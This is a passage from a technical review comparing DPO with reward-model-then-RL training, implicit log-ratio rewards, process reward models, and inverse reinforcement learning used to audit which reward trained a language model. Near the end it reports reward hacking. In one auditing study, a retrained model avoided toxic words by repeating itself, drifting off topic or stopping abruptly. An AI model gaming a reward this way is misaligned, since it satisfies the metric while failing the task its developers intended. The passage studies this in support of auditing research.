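Swamy's team favours the explanation that checking a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a checker only has to confirm that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a simple reward accurately from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for such rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to complicated rewards.

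Treating DPO's policy as a reward model doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the policy's logits are soft Q-values, which depend on every possible continuation of a text. Converting a Q-function into a policy takes one line of arithmetic, but converting a reward into either requires planning.

Swamy and colleagues first checked that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They then tested two tasks in which the reward should be no simpler than the policy.

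In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match those of a particular human-written summary. A reward model for this task must in effect store the human summaries, and a policy that knew them could copy them out. Online training brought no improvement, although the policy still had room to improve, since a second round of offline DPO helped slightly.

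These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But they changed the labels and the kind of text, and all the experiments used summaries and fairly small models. The roughly constant gap at different data sizes is weaker evidence. In theory, the advantage of a simpler reward should vanish with unlimited comparisons. Swamy's team suggests that the available data are still far from that point, but if so, almost any trend would fit the explanation.

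Gopalan's analysis offers another possible reason for the constant gap. The reward model and the policy shared an architecture, but this doesn't guarantee they could express the same rewards. If the policy's log ratios can't represent the true reward, more comparisons won't remove DPO's disadvantage. Training both methods on much larger data sets would help separate the two explanations, because the gap should shrink only if scarce data caused it.

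### Why developers still use DPO

The strongest reason to use DPO is that it takes less computation and work. Developers who use reward-then-RL have to train a second model, generate new responses, keep the KL penalty stable, and tune settings that can easily spoil a run. Lambert's version of the DPO loss takes four lines of code. The weakness of DPO is that developers get less control during training. Lambert notes that in DPO the data and β fix how far the policy should end up from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning can adjust the KL penalty as it runs.

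Some of DPO's reported disadvantage may also come from poor settings. Swamy's team spent a long time tuning their offline version, mainly by lowering the learning rate, and it scored much higher than in earlier studies. Online training still scored higher, but a developer with a small budget may do better with well-tuned DPO than with badly tuned reinforcement learning. The extra expense of online training may bring no benefit for short outputs, or for tasks where judging an output is as hard as writing one.

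The two approaches are also less distinct than they were in 2023. Swamy's winning method applied DPO's loss to fresh responses ranked by an explicit reward model. Raheja and Pochhi describe similar methods that alternate between generating new preference data and running DPO. According to Lambert, developers now refine a model through many rounds of feedback and training, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers.

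Researchers still study DPO in 2026. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September, adds margins for the strength of each preference and a correction for response length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these changes raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.4% to 21.6%. Such papers show that DPO is still used as a research baseline, but they reveal little about how the largest commercial models are trained. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues pointed to published training procedures for such models that relied on online reinforcement learning, including those of the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

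## How well log-ratio rewards rank new responses, 2024–2026

A developer who has trained a policy with DPO can already score responses, because the log-ratio reward needs only the policy and its reference model. If these scores are good enough, the log-ratio reward could replace an explicit reward model for tasks such as choosing the best of many answers or labelling new pairs for further training.

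The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. The test is lenient towards log ratios because it compares only responses to the same prompt, so a wrong value of β or an unknown constant for each prompt can't change the result.

### The first comparisons

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 80 public models on about 3,000 response pairs covering chat, trick questions, safety, maths and code, and on some older sets of human preferences. The best explicit reward model scored 89.0 out of 100 overall and the best DPO model scored 77.4. On the older sets, the DPO models did little better than guessing (Tülu 2 70B, for instance, got 52.8%), while the seven highest-ranked explicit models got 71–75%.

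One exception was the DPO model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which scored 70.2 on the trick questions, while Starling-RM-34B, an explicit model with a much better overall score, scored 57.2. The models also differed in size, base model and training data, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gap came from the log ratio. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) later collected harder questions, on which models scored about 20 points lower on average.

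Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each reward model learned from one data set, then ranked held-out pairs from that set and pairs from five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. The differences were modest, with the log ratio's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

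Lin's team then tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. The first test replaced Reddit posts with news articles as prompts. The second kept the same kind of prompt but used responses written by a different language model. The log ratio did worse in both tests.

Even modest errors can matter if the scores guide further training. Starting from a Gemma 2B policy trained with DPO, Lin and colleagues generated new responses, labelled them with either the explicit reward model or the log ratio, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels but only to 11.1% with the log ratio's. The experiment used only one small policy, but the result fits the earlier finding that DPO benefits from new responses ranked by an explicit model.

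### What one training step changes

These experiments left the cause of the gap unclear. Both types of reward model start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same data, so they differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether this difference causes the gap in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

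An explicit reward model scores a response with a weighted sum, $u\cdot h(x,y)$, of the entries in the language model's hidden representation $h$ of the prompt $x$ and full response $y$. A policy instead computes the logits for the next token by multiplying the representation of the text so far by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token.

To see how training affects other responses, Razin and colleagues first assumed that the representations stay fixed and that training changes only the weights $u$ or the table. Suppose a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. One training step then changes the explicit score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

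$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta\,g\;h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the current scores give to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a response can gain even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

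The change in a log-ratio reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts (the representations of the text before each token) times a coefficient. For a token $v'$ in context $c'$ of the new response and a token $v$ in context $c$ of the training response, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf 1[v'=v]-\pi(v'\mid c)-\pi(v\mid c')+\sum_w\pi(w\mid c)\,\pi(w\mid c').$$

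The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Pairs involving the preferred response count positively, and pairs involving the rejected one count negatively. The coefficient is positive for matching tokens but often negative for different tokens that could replace each other. Making a response more likely can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

In this example, a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and there are four possible one-word answers. In the training data, the judge prefers "Yes" to "No". The last column shows how much each log-ratio reward changes after one small step, in units of the step size.

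| Answer | Probability before training | In the training data? | Change in log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | Preferred | +0.7 |
| Sure | 40% | No | −0.3 |
| No | 10% | Rejected | −1.3 |
| Never | 10% | No | −0.3 |

The step raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. It doesn't change the other two logits, so "Sure" and "Never" lose the same share of their probability and remain tied. An explicit model would rank "Sure" above "Never" if its representations placed "Sure" near "Yes" and "Never" near "No".

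Razin and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation, assuming fixed representations, single-token responses, a small enough learning rate, and training data that both types of model can fit perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the log-ratio model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts, because the rows for those tokens never change. The explicit model does better if the representations are suitable. One direction separates the preferred from the rejected representations in the training data by the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

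In practice, training changes the whole network, and long responses share many tokens. The theorem identifies a possible cause of the gap but can't show how much it matters in real reward models.

### Reworded responses and new subjects

The first test resembled the yes-or-no example, except that training could change every parameter. Razin's team wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Using four small language models, they trained explicit and log-ratio reward models to favour agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the team reworded the responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1.00, while the log-ratio models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

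An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, because the log-ratio models ranked disagreement first almost every time. When responses are several tokens long, a paraphrase of the preferred answer can have contexts more like that answer's, so training can lower its score more than that of a paraphrased disagreement. The experiment is an extreme case because training used only eight responses, but it shows that a model can rank familiar wording perfectly and still be almost always wrong on new wording.

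The second set of tests used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned either from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, or from RewardMATH, which pairs correct and incorrect maths solutions. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
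| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, with responses reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The RewardMATH results are the strongest evidence for the explanation. Both types of reward ranked familiar maths pairs almost perfectly, but the log ratio did hardly better than guessing on pairs from another source.

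The UltraFeedback results are less clear-cut. Rewording and translation reduced the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the log-ratio models' by only 4.4, but the log-ratio models were still less accurate afterwards because they had been less accurate to begin with. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the same cause, since even held-out responses from the same collection use different words from the training responses. That is plausible, but Lin's team found no consistent gap on familiar data after choosing their training settings on UltraFeedback, so the size of the gap may also depend on tuning.

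On new subjects, the log-ratio models trained on UltraFeedback were about 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones. In theory, explicit models should have no special advantage there, but this doesn't explain why they did worse, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. Lin and colleagues mainly tested transfer between collections of chats, answers and summaries, not to maths or code, so their result doesn't contradict this one. An explicit model is the safer choice for familiar subjects in new wording, but the evidence doesn't support choosing it for every kind of unfamiliar data.

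Razin's team also tested two other differences between the types. A log-ratio reward uses the representations of unfinished text as well as that of the full response, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Neither difference explains the gap, which remained when the team trained explicit models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens and when they removed the reference policy from the log-ratio models. A third type of reward model, in which a language model is asked whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" is the score, behaved like the explicit models.

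After adjustment for scale, the explicit models also scored responses further apart, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations on familiar chat pairs compared with 0.81 for the log ratio. Reinforcement learning tends to progress slowly when rewards are close together, so an explicit model may be more useful for training even where the two types rank responses equally well.

### Recognising answers that the policy cannot write

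Another explanation for the gap is that a log-ratio model might have to learn to produce good answers, which is harder than recognising them, the only task an explicit reward model has to learn. Raising a response's score under a log-ratio model means making the policy more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the policy's probability of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. This is possible because the score measures how much more likely an answer has become, and an answer can become far more likely while remaining very rare. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the probability rises by a factor of at most about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45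 million attempts to write one, even though its log ratios can rank all the answers correctly.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Both types of reward model were built on Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, and learned to prefer real cycles to other orderings of the same points. On new networks, the explicit models were 98.0% accurate and the log-ratio models 99.3%. The policies behind the log-ratio models generated no correct cycles, even for the networks they had trained on.

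This refutes the claim that a log-ratio model must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that a simple reward is easier to learn than a policy from limited data. The theorem shows that an accurate log-ratio model exists, but not how many comparisons are needed to train one, and the experiment covers one artificial task that both types of model learned almost perfectly. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing correct answers may still help explain why DPO often produces worse policies than reward-then-RL.

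### Public models and changes of style

Later benchmarks are broader but less controlled. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses that differed in style, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response and reworded every prompt twice. A reward model that favours one style regardless of the prompt will fail, because each response is the right answer to one of the prompts.

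| Model | Type | Correct pairs | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Log ratio | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Log ratio | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

Zhou and Li cite the 7-point gap between the two Tülu models, which share a base model, as evidence that explicit reward models are better judges than log-ratio models. The controlled experiments found a difference in the same direction, but the size of this gap means little. The benchmark includes only two log-ratio models, and it tested existing models that differ in training data as well as type. Scores also vary more among the explicit models, with 20 points between the best and the worst. One of them, RM-Mistral-7B, did no better than guessing.

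The log ratios were fairly stable when only the prompt's wording changed. The two log-ratio models ranked the four responses identically for all three versions of a prompt in 59% and 56% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. This is compatible with Razin's explanation, which concerns new wording in the responses.

Explicit models have trouble with new wording too. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how ten kinds of change to prompts and responses affected the confidence of 26 public models in the right answer. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms, or translating the responses, significantly reduced the confidence of most models, including most of the explicit ones. Of the two DPO models, Tülu 2 13B showed no significant loss from any of the changes, while SOLAR 10.7B had the largest losses of all when the responses became longer or gained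 headings and lists. Training data and base models evidently matter a great deal, so a developer can't judge a reward model's robustness from its type alone.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A log ratio splits into one term per token, so it can also score individual steps in a response, which an ordinary explicit reward model can't do without extra training. This is attractive for maths, where a developer can check a final answer automatically but needs much more work to find which step went wrong.

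To train what they call implicit process reward models, Yuan and colleagues collected eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. In one version, they trained the model so that the logistic function of a solution's total log ratio predicted this label. In another, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and used the DPO loss. In both versions, they scored each step by summing the log ratios of its tokens, and used the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution.

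They compared these models with Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by trying several continuations from it. The test was to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three different language models.

| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probabilities, no further training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
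| Log ratios trained to predict correctness | 48.4% |
| Log ratios trained with DPO | 50.4% |

The untrained Llama model's log-probabilities alone gave more than half of the log ratios' improvement over taking a single solution, so the labels account for only part of that improvement.

Learning to score solutions also made most of the models worse at solving problems. The base model solved 45.2% of the test problems, while the version trained with DPO, which was the best at choosing solutions, solved only 25.8%. A version trained with another loss, KTO, was the worst at choosing but solved 46.6%, slightly more than the base model. Like the Hamiltonian experiment, these results show that a policy's ability to rank solutions can differ greatly from its ability to write them.

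Log-ratio rewards can identify good complete solutions even if their step scores are wrong, because training constrains only the total. Gao and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and use. If a correct solution has two tokens, for example, log-ratio rewards of 2 and 0 fit the label as well as rewards of −1 and 3, because both pairs add up to 2. But the second pair makes the first token look like a mistake.

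Their remedy, prefix-value learning, uses the average log-ratio reward of the first $t$ tokens,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

and training pushes it up at every point in a correct solution and down at every point in an incorrect one. In the example, the averages are 2 and 1 for the first division and −1 and 1 for the second. Leaving out a safety margin that Gao's team adds, the average loss is 0.22 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so training now favours the first.

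When every step of a failed solution is labelled bad, the labels depend on the outcome, so even valid steps get bad labels. If many solutions start the same way, the fraction that reach a correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point.

The new training hardly changed accuracy in choosing between complete solutions of a familiar kind. With the language model Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 46.7% for Yuan's approach and 47.3% for an explicit reward model. The training helped more in locating mistakes in solutions written in an unfamiliar format. On ProcessBench, the score rose from 42.2 to 45.6 with Qwen3-8B and from 27.9 to 34.0 with Llama 3.2 1B, while the explicit reward model scored 45.3 and 27.3. A log ratio can therefore match or beat an explicit reward model at judging steps if training covers the partial scores that developers will use.

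The best weighting depends on the task. With a smaller Qwen model, giving more weight to the later parts of each solution improved the choice between complete solutions, and giving more to the earlier parts improved the detection of mistakes.

Gao's team also added the step scores to reinforcement learning that already rewarded correct final answers. They trained four policies this way and measured average accuracy on five maths tests. Scores from a model trained with DPO raised accuracy for two policies and lowered it for the other two. Prefix-value scores raised accuracy for all four. The increase was from 33.5% to 36.3% with Qwen3-8B, but only 0.1 points for one policy.

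## Inferring rewards from language models and their demonstrations, 2024–2026

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on written demonstrations before collecting comparisons of its responses. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from those demonstrations for use in further training. Researchers also apply it to a finished model's responses to infer what its training rewarded. Developers can accept any reward that improves the next model, but auditors want to identify the reward that was actually used.

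### One extra term in next-token training

Fine-tuning on demonstrations normally raises the probability of each token the expert wrote, given the text before it, which is behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that it differs from this by a single term. With rewards and values in units of β, the loss for an expert's token $a$ after the text $s$ is

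$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the reward that the inverse soft Bellman operator assigns to the token, so λ controls a penalty on large implied rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The program computes $V$ from the model's logits and uses only the expert's text, so it doesn't need a second network or new responses.

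The penalty ties each token's probability to the values of the text before and after it. It also makes the policy less confident. If the demonstrations in the two-step example take L 73.1% of the time, ordinary fine-tuning reproduces that figure, while the penalty without discounting lowers it to 71.3% at λ = 0.1 and 66.4% at λ = 0.5.

Wulfmeier's team fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, maths and translation. IQ-Learn matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning on task performance, most clearly in maths, and produced more varied responses. Lower confidence doesn't fully explain these results, because adding a plain entropy bonus to ordinary fine-tuning gave a worse trade-off between variety and performance. IQ-Learn was also less prone to overfitting on small sets of summaries. On the smallest T5 model, each IQ-Learn update took 196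 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the largest, it took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031. An online version, which also learns from the model's own responses, needed more computation and increased variety but barely improved accuracy.

Nobody knows the true reward behind human-written text, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether the implied rewards of new responses tracked standard task scores. For the online version, the rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries (measured by word overlap with a reference), 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. For ordinary fine-tuning, it was between −0.05 and 0.04. They suggest that the correlation for maths was low because maths answers are scored only on the final number. The correlations show that the extracted rewards contain information about quality. However, the team did not train another model on these rewards,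 so the results do not show whether they would remain reliable under optimisation.

### A reward from two fine-tuning checkpoints

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning already solves a reduced form of the IQ-Learn problem. The proof assumes that each token simply extends the text, that there is no discounting, and that nothing penalises large rewards. Under these assumptions, IQ-Learn reduces to behavioural cloning, and they conclude that a fine-tuned model contains a reward for every token.

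The argument is correct but proves less than it seems to, because its reward is the trivial estimator, the model's own log-probability. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where μ measures the curvature of the reward penalty. This bound doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty and so no positive μ.

Log-probabilities also make a poor training reward because they are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the policy learns to write short responses. Li's team therefore subtracted the log-probabilities of a baseline, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

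$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s).$$

This reward is high for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. The halfway point worked best as the baseline in tests. An earlier baseline made the rewards larger and noisier, and a later one left too little difference to learn from.

Suppose a model in the two-step example takes L 60% of the time halfway through fine-tuning and 70% at the end. The reward for L is then 0.442 higher than for R. Further training on this reward, with β = 1 and a KL penalty for moving away from the final model, raises the probability of L to 78.4%. The method continues in the direction fine-tuning was already moving, so it can overshoot the expert, as it does here if the expert takes L 73.1% of the time.

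Li and colleagues tested it on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations written by language models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each new model's responses over the fine-tuned model's on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where 50% means no change.

| Model | Reward at every token | Total reward given at the end | Reward without the baseline |
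|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

The baseline accounts for most of the improvement. Dividing the reward among tokens made a large difference only for Mistral. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the four models gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The team also tried to undo the shaping by adding back the values computed from the model's logits, but this lowered the Arena-Hard win rates by 2 to 9 points. The drop is unsurprising because ordinary fine-tuning leaves those values arbitrary.

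The evidence that the reward identifies individual mistakes is weaker. In one maths solution, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

A developer can also learn an explicit reward model from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe a loop in which the policy answers the same prompts as the experts, the reward model learns to score the experts' responses above the policy's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward. SPIN also pairs expert responses with the policy's, but trains the policy on these pairs directly. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model that scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, the loop reached 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two, while SPIN reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. This resembles the advantage over DPO of learning a reward model and then applying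 reinforcement learning, although one model and one data set can't show how often SPIN collapses.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) make the reward easier to interpret by basing it on a small set of features of the whole response. Their method, PARED, trains a small discriminator that uses only those features to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses. They report improvements from using the reward to choose among responses and to train the policy, whether or not the model had already been fine-tuned.

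*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) combines demonstrations and comparisons in one reward model. Earlier work in robotics had done this with Bayesian methods and hand-picked features, while this method allows the reward to be a neural network. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the reward model minimises

$$-w_D\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_E)-r(x,y'))\big]-w_P\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big].$$

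Here $y_E$ is the expert's response, $y'$ is one from the current policy, and $w_D$ and $w_P$ are the weights on each kind of data. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. When $w_D=0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy and the method reduces to reward-then-RL.

Demonstrations help constrain the rewards of responses that nobody compared. If the policy starts producing such a response, it appears as $y'$ and its reward falls. But this assumes that experts write better responses than the policy. For the clumsy demonstrator in the two-step example, demonstrations alone imply a reward gap of −1 between L and R. If the same person prefers the L run in 73.1% of comparisons, the comparisons imply a gap of 1. Maximising the two likelihoods together with equal weights gives a gap of zero, which is worse than using the comparisons alone.

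On RewardBench, the joint reward model scored 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons and 51.2% for DPO's log ratio. Nearly all the gain over comparisons alone came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Scores on safety and difficult chat questions hardly changed. Demonstrations may help most where they cover skills missing from the comparisons.

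### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor may have no access to the data that shaped a model, but may be able to collect responses from the model and from the version that existed before training. Suppose one of two responses, A and B, came from the trained policy π and the other from the reference policy. The probability that A came from the trained policy is

$$\frac{\pi(A)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi(A)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)+\pi(B)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\Big).$$

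This is the Bradley–Terry formula. If an auditor labels the newer response in every pair as preferred and fits a flexible reward model, the result is the log-ratio reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *IR³* for one new response among several old ones. The auditor needs only text, whereas calculating the log ratio directly requires both models' probabilities.

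Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this kind of inference on models whose training reward they knew. They trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They took non-toxic responses from the trained models and toxic ones from the original models, and fitted a linear reward function on the language model's internal representations. Their maximum-margin loss pushes the reward of the non-toxic response above that of the toxic one, and penalises wrongly ranked pairs more heavily than it rewards correctly ranked ones.

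The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 85% in predicting human preferences, but the detailed results are for the simpler task of sorting 500 sentences into toxic and non-toxic. Accuracy on that task was 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Choosing the pairs by toxicity also built the target into the method's input, and an auditor who didn't already suspect toxicity couldn't have built those pairs.

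The method could achieve high accuracy without recovering the training reward. Both inferred rewards sorted the sentences slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the reward, so neither can be identical to it. Joselowitz's team also saved the reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight versions had F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), yet some gave large positive rewards to harmless text and others gave large negative rewards to toxic text.

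A single classifier supplied the original reward, so this non-uniqueness came from the fitting method. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap between correctly ranked outputs widens, so without a cap the size of the reward depends on when training stops. It is therefore hard to accept Joselowitz and colleagues' view that the non-uniqueness is a strength because it offers a variety of rewards that could reflect different human preferences. They acknowledge that limiting the range of reward values would reduce the problem.

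### What retraining can test

As a further check, Joselowitz's team retrained the models on the inferred rewards. The table shows the probability of a toxic response on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| On the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| On the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| On a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

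The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The larger model provides little evidence, because even the true reward barely changed its behaviour.

Retraining can expose a reward that predicts well on existing text but fails when a policy optimises it. But it can't show that a developer used that reward. An auditor who starts from the original model, keeps the same β and trains on the exact log-ratio reward will always reproduce the finished model, whatever process created it.

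In the earlier example of training that stopped too soon, the policy took L 60% of the time, and its log-ratio reward had a gap of 0.405 instead of the true 1. Retraining on that inferred reward from the same uniform policy gives 60% again, so the reward passes the test despite being wrong. Starting from a policy that takes L 20% of the time would reveal the error, because the inferred reward leads to 27.3% and the true reward to 40.5%. A stronger audit would compare training from several starting points, but that requires access to the original reward, which researchers have only in controlled experiments.

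### Emphasising the pairs a reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which they call failures. Their reward is the sum of two parts. One is trained on all pairs, and the other is trained only on failures, with a loss that requires a wider gap between the two rewards in a pair. One version of the method identifies failures from the reward gap alone, and another also uses toxicity labels.

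They prove that stricter requirements leave fewer rewards that fit. But a smaller set helps only if it still contains rewards close to the true one. Language models sample their responses, so the trained model sometimes writes the worse response of a pair. In the two-step example, suppose the original policy takes L half of the time and the trained one takes it 73.1% of the time. The trained policy then takes R in 26.9% of the pairs where the two differ. Tripling the weight of the pairs where it takes R changes the inferred gap from 1 to −0.10, so R appears better.

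Patel's team trained models with 135 million to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, then collected 20,000 pairs of old and new responses for each model family. The table shows results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The last column gives the distance between inferred and true scores after adjusting for scale and level, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
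|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures identified with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures identified from reward gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The method that classified text best was further from the true reward than either standard method. The paper's text reports that this method had the smallest distance, but its table shows otherwise. Labels brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, though an auditor may not have labels for the behaviour in question.

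Retraining gave a more favourable result. Training another model, SmolLM2-360M, on a failure-aware reward left about 6% of its responses toxic, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true reward. A reward can therefore help reduce toxicity without closely matching the original scores. But when few pairs contained both a toxic and a non-toxic response, the failure-aware method did no better than the standard methods and sometimes did worse.

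### Measuring uncertainty about the inferred reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from the language model, and they update the distribution over the weights in five rounds, each with new pairs. Their models have up to 8 billion parameters.

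The distribution narrowed in every round, which the paper interprets as evidence of less ambiguity. Some narrowing is inevitable, because more data reduce the uncertainty of a Bayesian estimate even when its assumptions are wrong. Uncertainty also rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this relationship follows from the formula for the variance of a weighted sum of features, but high uncertainty can still be a useful warning that text is unfamiliar.

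The retraining test was more informative. Training on the average reward after the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. An auditor who checked only whether this reward separated toxic from non-toxic text could have missed the problem. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

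Bou's team also tried the method on helpfulness, a less clear-cut goal. The inferred reward agreed with held-out pairs about 73% of the time, and increasing the model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly helped.

### Finding and removing reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested reward recovery on a wider range of goals. They trained Llama 2 7B separately on five known reward models, some for general helpfulness and others for safety. For each trained model, they fitted a separate reward network to recognise one new response among four old ones. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on 84–88% of pairs.

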